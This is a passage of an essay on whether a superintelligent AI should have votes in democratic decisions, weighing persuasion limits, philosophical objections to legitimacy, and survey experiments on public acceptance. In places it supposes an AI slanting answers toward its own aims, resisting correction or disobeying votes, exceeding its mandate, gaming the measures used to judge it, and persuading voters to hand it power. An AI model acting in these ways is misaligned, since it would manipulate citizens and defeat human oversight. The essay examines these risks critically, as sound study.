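A ban on campaigning would stop the AI from asking for votes, but people would still ask it questions. Just before the midterms, researchers put election questions to ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 American users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But when it could draw on its memory of the user, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, apparently through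 what they emphasised.

The lean was small, and because it followed each user's existing views, it wouldn't push the whole electorate in one direction. But an AI with its own aims could slant every answer the same way, and no single answer would look like campaigning.

Bans that apply only during campaigns would be particularly weak. When asked about a week after the midterms whom users should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). A total democracy would always have another vote coming, so the ban would have to be permanent. It would also have to cover other AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, which suggests that campaigners could build their own persuasive AIs.

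Limiting how much and how fast the AI can write has better experimental support than any of these safeguards, because it removed the AI's advantage over trained debaters. It would also give voters more time to think about each claim. But a superintelligence might find ways to persuade people that don't depend on how much it writes, and it could still talk to a million voters at once.

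## Whether the results would be legitimate

Suppose the safeguards against manipulation work, the million humans in the standard example split evenly on a new tax, and the AI's vote passes it. Half the humans must now pay a tax they voted against, and no human cast the deciding vote. If a human had cast it, most of the losers would accept that they had lost fairly. Whether they should also accept the AI's vote depends on whether the procedure is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make binding decisions, and it could lack that right even if the tax was a good idea.

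Political philosophers have developed several objections that bear on this case. Most are objections to rule by experts or by an AI, whereas an AI with one vote among a million does not rule anybody.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should be in charge because they know best. A dietitian, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat but has no right to force him to eat it. Rost (2026) applies this point to superintelligence in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Even if the AI would make better policy, Rost argues, its superior knowledge would not by itself give it a right to command others, so AI rule would need some further justification.

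Defenders of expert rule can reply that a patient who ignores a dietitian mainly harms himself, whereas voters who ignore a flood warning endanger their neighbours too. People who would suffer from a bad decision have some claim to a competent one. This gives voters a good reason to listen to the AI, but a weaker reason to let it overrule them, because they could also reach a competent decision by taking its advice.

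An AI with one vote has no authority over anyone, and that vote can be justified without claiming that the AI knows better. Estlund's point matters once designers give the AI extra votes for its accuracy. With the 11,500 votes that the accuracy formula gave it for an electorate of 10,000 blocs, the AI would overrule human majorities in close votes, and the only justification would be that it is usually right.

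Courts have already had to distinguish advising on a decision from making it. Rost describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. Judges could consider the estimate but could not let it determine the sentence. This rule works as long as judges can form their own view of the offender. If a program were so much better than judges that they always deferred to it, it would determine sentences despite the ruling.

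### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals and people to be able to see this. Rost argues that citizens might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence was treating them as equals. If so, AI rule would fail Christiano's test even if the AI did treat them as equals.

However, people can often check a rule without examining how anyone thinks. If everyone has one vote and officials count the ballots in public, a citizen can see that her vote counts as much as the AI's. She doesn't need to know how the AI or her neighbours think. An AI with one vote therefore passes the test easily.

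Extra votes for an AI are harder to judge. Mill's plural voting would have signalled to less educated citizens that their opinions counted for less than their neighbours'. An AI with 100,000 votes would not rank citizens this way, because every human would still have an equal vote. But each would visibly count for less than the AI, and if a company controlled the AI's votes, the company's owners would have more power than other citizens.

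Equal ballots can also hide unequal influence. An AI that persuaded 20,000 people to switch sides would still count as one voter among a million. Newspaper owners and rich donors already have such influence, and democracies usually respond by limiting spending or requiring disclosure, not by taking away their votes. Christiano's test therefore supports limiting the AI's persuasion more than it supports banning the AI from voting.

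### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. In his view, those who use this power must justify it with "public reason", meaning reasons that citizens can understand. If people cannot understand a superintelligence's reasons, they cannot judge whether those reasons are acceptable, so laws based on them would not be legitimate by Rawls's standard.

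Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. An AI is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reached a conclusion, a problem engineers might solve. It is incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can understand it because the judge has the same kind of mind. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow.

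But checking an argument is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a student can check in an afternoon. An AI might likewise find a reason for a policy that no human would have thought of but that many humans could assess. If it could use only reasons that humans could assess, it would lose some but not all of its advantage.

In a joint vote, the strength of the objection depends on how much human support a measure needs. If a million humans vote and the AI has one vote, a measure needs at least 500,000 human supporters, who can give their reasons for it. If the AI has a third of all votes, it needs the support of only a quarter of the humans. If it has a majority, it needs no human support, and a law could take effect even if no human could explain the reasons for it.

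Jürgen Habermas instead requires that laws come from discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost thinks a superintelligence would fail this test too, because it does not participate in human communication. That seems doubtful for an AI that argues with millions of people every day. A stronger objection seems to be that people and the AI would not be equals in such a discussion.

### Domination by a friendly AI

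Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in a person's choices. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues on this basis that solving the alignment problem would not be enough:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests.
2. A friendly superintelligence would have this power, even if it never used it.
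3. People living under a friendly superintelligence would therefore not be free.

Sparrow discusses the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that humans, if lucky, might end up as the machines' pets. Humans would still have the status of pets even if the machines treated them kindly.

An AI whose values make it incapable of wanting to harm people lacks real power to harm them only if they can still correct it, either because it lets them or because it cannot stop them. Otherwise, people would depend on its values staying the same and could do nothing if those values changed.

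Taking away the AI's vote would not make anyone freer in Sparrow's sense. The AI he describes is a master because of what it could do to people whether or not it had a vote. His argument is therefore more an objection to building a superintelligence that nobody can control than to letting one vote. Rost adds that republicans, the philosophers who value non-domination, usually respond to domination by reforming institutions. Reform is much less useful when the domination comes from a gap in ability.

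Designers can, however, prevent the AI from dominating humans through voting by limiting how many votes it has. An AI with more than half of the votes could change any law at will, so it would dominate humans even if it always voted as they wished. An AI with 100,000 votes would need about 450,000 humans to vote with it, so it could not impose a law alone, but it could choose the winner whenever two human camps were evenly matched. With one vote, it would have no more control over the law than any citizen.

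### A people's own achievements

Sean Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI, but that his Collective Moral Achievement Objection does. He argues that a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, should have an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement, and that epistocracy is flawed even when it makes correct decisions because no form of it provides this opportunity.

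Citizens who argue about slavery, change their minds and vote to end it have done something their descendants can be proud of. If an AI orders abolition instead, the slaves still go free, but the people have achieved little.

The slaves would have every reason to prefer being freed by an order today to waiting 20 years for a moral achievement. A people's moral record matters much less than the suffering of those it wrongs, so Donahue's objection cannot justify allowing serious harm that an AI could prevent. It might justify accepting somewhat worse decisions when the stakes are lower.

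The objection almost disappears if the AI has only one vote. A measure that 700,000 humans support is their achievement whether or not the AI agrees. Giving the AI more votes makes it less clear who is responsible. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* describes democracy as a process of collective decision that involves both agency and accountability. If a law passed with 46% of the human votes and 100,000 votes from the AI, the people could not take full credit for it, and could deny responsibility if it turned out badly.

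Publishing the human count separately would show people which laws they had passed themselves, but not how many voters had just followed the AI's advice. If people followed that advice on every question, they would have little to be proud of, even if the AI had no vote.

### Rost's six conditions

Rost combines several of these concerns into six conditions for any AI in government. He applies them to a superintelligence with limited authority, not to a joint vote. The AI decides alone in one area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep control of everything else, can override the AI or dissolve its role, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

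Rost finds structural failures on four of the six conditions, which would persist however engineers built the AI. Better institutions might remedy two of these failures. The other two need new theory, because existing ideas of justification and control assume that the people in charge think roughly as everyone else does. He also finds problems with accountability and corrigibility that technical progress might solve. The last column of the table applies his conditions to an AI with one vote in the standard example.

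| Condition | Problem for Rost's AI | Possible remedy | AI with one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New theory | Human supporters can give reasons for each law |
| Non-domination | Nobody can effectively contest its power | New theory | Its ballot does not dominate anyone, but its abilities might |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest effective level) | Its mandate tends to grow | Better institutions | In a total democracy, it votes on every subject |
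| Institutional resilience | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions | Voting can continue without it |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its work | Technical progress | Ordinary voters don't have to justify their votes either |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It could resist | Technical progress | Humans can outvote it, but it might not obey |

The AI's mandate could grow in three ways, according to Rost. Legislatures might give it new subjects because it had handled earlier ones well. The AI might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards. Or it might point out, correctly, that its subject was connected to others. An AI's voting weight could grow in much the same way. An electorate pleased with an AI that had 1,000 votes might give it 10,000, then 100,000, and each increase would be democratic.

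Rost's most original claim is that under a superintelligence, several safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders, see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. Each of these checks depends on legislators being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves, so all of them would fail if legislators could not.

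He considers the objection that he has chosen conditions that a superintelligence is bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, so not everything is bound to fail them. This only partly answers the objection, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate an agent well enough for the usual checks to work, which means the checks fail by definition. It remains unclear how often a real superintelligence would create such a gap. It might do so on economic policy for the next 50 years but not on the route of a new road.

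### Keeping AI out of binding decisions

Revel and Pénigaud reject a binding role for AI summaries of public opinion. They would use them like a compass, to show possible directions without prescribing a route. A good summary should let citizens recognise themselves in it and help them reflect on what they want. If officials treated it as a decision, people might rely on it too much and gradually lose power, or leaders might use it to justify what they had already decided.

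A joint vote keeps the human votes, so this argument applies only to some versions of it. It applies if the AI votes for whatever it thinks most citizens want. If such an AI reverses a human vote on a stadium, it is treating its own estimate as the true will of the people. The argument does not apply to an AI that votes on its own assessment of the issue, because that AI does not claim to know what the people want.

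*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use language models to summarise opinions, combine them, represent individual voters or run discussions. Lazar and Manuali conclude that these models "should be kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". One reason they give is that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the results are good. Another is that people who are unequal and deeply divided need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests. They would instead use language models in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

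More accurate models would not resolve these concerns, because a citizen whose vote a model predicts correctly has still not taken part in the decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), for example, describes models trained on the choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates in 2022. The models predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that people always prefer their own side's policies.

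An AI with its own vote does not replace any human voter, and anyone can still check the count. People would lose the value of taking part only if they stopped voting because they expected the AI to choose better. Transparency is a greater problem if the AI has many votes, since a ballot that nobody can explain might then decide the result. Lazar and Manuali's reasons do not depend on the models being bad at politics, so the great advances in AI since 2024 do not undermine them.

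### Consent and good service

The simplest argument for a joint vote is that people could choose it. If citizens approved it in a referendum in which the AI had no ballot, they would be using their right to govern themselves, much as they do when they create an independent central bank. Those who voted against it would not have consented, but every constitution also governs people who did not consent to it. A high threshold, such as approval by 60% of registered voters, would reduce the number of people who had to live under a scheme they opposed.

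The AI would also have to stay out of the campaign, because it could otherwise persuade people to give it power. The ballot paper would have to state how large a human majority is needed to overrule the AI, because this is not obvious from the AI's share of the votes.

Consent counts for more if people can withdraw it. Rost thinks the theory most favourable to AI authority is fiduciary theory, which treats a government somewhat like a trustee. People need not have chosen the trustee, as long as it acts in their interests and they can end the arrangement. They must be able to end it in practice as well as in law. If no human official still knew how to write a budget after 30 years of AI advice, a legal right to dismiss the AI would be of little use. A state could keep the right usable by having humans make some decisions without the AI every year.

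On Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have, whether or not they have consented to it. A hiker who wants to stay alive has a reason to avoid avalanches, and she will probably do better by obeying a warden's closure signs than by judging the snow herself. She needs evidence that the warden is usually right, but does not need to understand how he decides. A superintelligence could therefore have legitimate authority even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

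Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but doubts that people could check a superintelligence's record. Its decisions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise, and it might influence the measures people used to judge it. An experiment could help if, for example, a country picked 50 towns at random to follow the AI's housing advice for five years and compared them with 50 that did not. But an AI that knew about the comparison might try to improve the statistics without improving the housing.

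Even if the AI did well, Raz's argument would not clearly justify giving it a vote. By his argument, if people do better by following the AI on flood defences, they should follow it rather than count its view as one among a million. The AI has no authority on how much risk to accept if people do no better by following it on that question. The argument fits an AI with authority over particular subjects better than one with a fixed share of the votes on everything.

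### Whether a people can bind its successors

A referendum shows only what its voters want. Fifty years later, most of those voters will be dead, and their grandchildren will live under a scheme they never chose. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that constitutions and laws should expire after 19 years.

Most constitutions bind later generations. This is easiest to defend when the rules protect those generations' power to decide for themselves, as a guarantee of free elections does. Giving an AI a permanent third of the votes would weaken that power, because future humans would need a three-quarters majority to outvote it. A permanent single vote would have almost no effect. The case for an expiry date on the AI's voting rights therefore becomes stronger as its share of the votes increases.

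In the past, people could sometimes replace a constitution by breaking its rules. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to any amendment. The present Constitution replaced them, though it required only nine of the 13 states to ratify it. If a superintelligence enforced the original rules, later generations might not be able to do this.

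A people may therefore adopt joint voting for itself, but it has no good claim to make the scheme permanent. Rost's requirement of periodic reauthorisation would help if only humans voted on renewal. The periods should be short enough that people who remember governing without the AI can vote in the first few renewals. After that, most voters would have no experience of the alternative, and renewal could become a formality.

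### Whether citizens would accept the results

People might accept a procedure that fails the philosophers' tests, or reject one that passes. No known experiment has given an AI a vote in a binding public ballot, but several have tested how people react when humans and AI share a decision.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, gave 572 members of an online panel one of three descriptions of how the European Union sets its budget. In one, politicians decided alone, and in another, an AI did. In the third, the AI made proposals and politicians passed them. The budget was the same in all three.

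Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, less in the mixed process, and the least when the AI decided alone. But even the politicians' process scored only 1.9 out of 5 on this measure. Participants did not rate the mixed process as significantly less fair than the politicians' process, or its result as less acceptable. The process with the AI alone scored lower on both. The panel consisted of volunteers and did not represent the general population.

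A later experiment on choosing sites for wind turbines had similar results. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, surveyed 1,205 Germans in 2022. Participants read that either an AI or a citizens' council had proposed the sites, which a public authority then had to approve. They rated citizens' say in the decision about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI made the proposals. This small gap may reflect the appeal of a citizens' council more than any dislike of AI. Ratings of the fairness of the process or its results did not detectably differ. Presenting energy as a matter of national security did not make the AI's role more acceptable.

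Humans had the final say in both mixed processes, so the AI in these experiments was an influential adviser rather than a voter. Research on how much weight each party should have in a decision is closer to a joint vote. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* reports three British studies in which people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts, and preferred it to advise. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025) found in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* that people also want those three groups to have different amounts of influence, so unequal weights were not in themselves the problem.

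Many people seem to separate expertise from authority much as Estlund does. The Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, most of them under 35. More than a third agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Yet 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than humans. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose to decide with an AI helping them understand the issues, and only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. A widely shared explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

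The benefits of AI may not remove this reluctance. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which hearing about the advantages of AI for routine tasks increased people's trust in government. It also reports a tension between this gain in trust and people's sense of control.

A decision's legitimacy matters most to the people it goes against. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tests a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In the experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display made the process seem more legitimate to them and improved their understanding of other people's perspectives.

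This suggests that people accept defeat more easily when they can see what the issue means to those who disagree with them. An AI voter might have no personal experiences to share. It could explain to the losers why it voted for the tax, but not how the tax would affect its own life. To test whether this matters, researchers could tell people that they lost by a single vote, and vary whether they say a human or an AI cast it.

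Surveys would be less useful once a superintelligence existed. If it could persuade people to support a tax, it could probably also persuade them that it had a right to vote on the tax. Their acceptance would then be weak evidence that the vote was legitimate.
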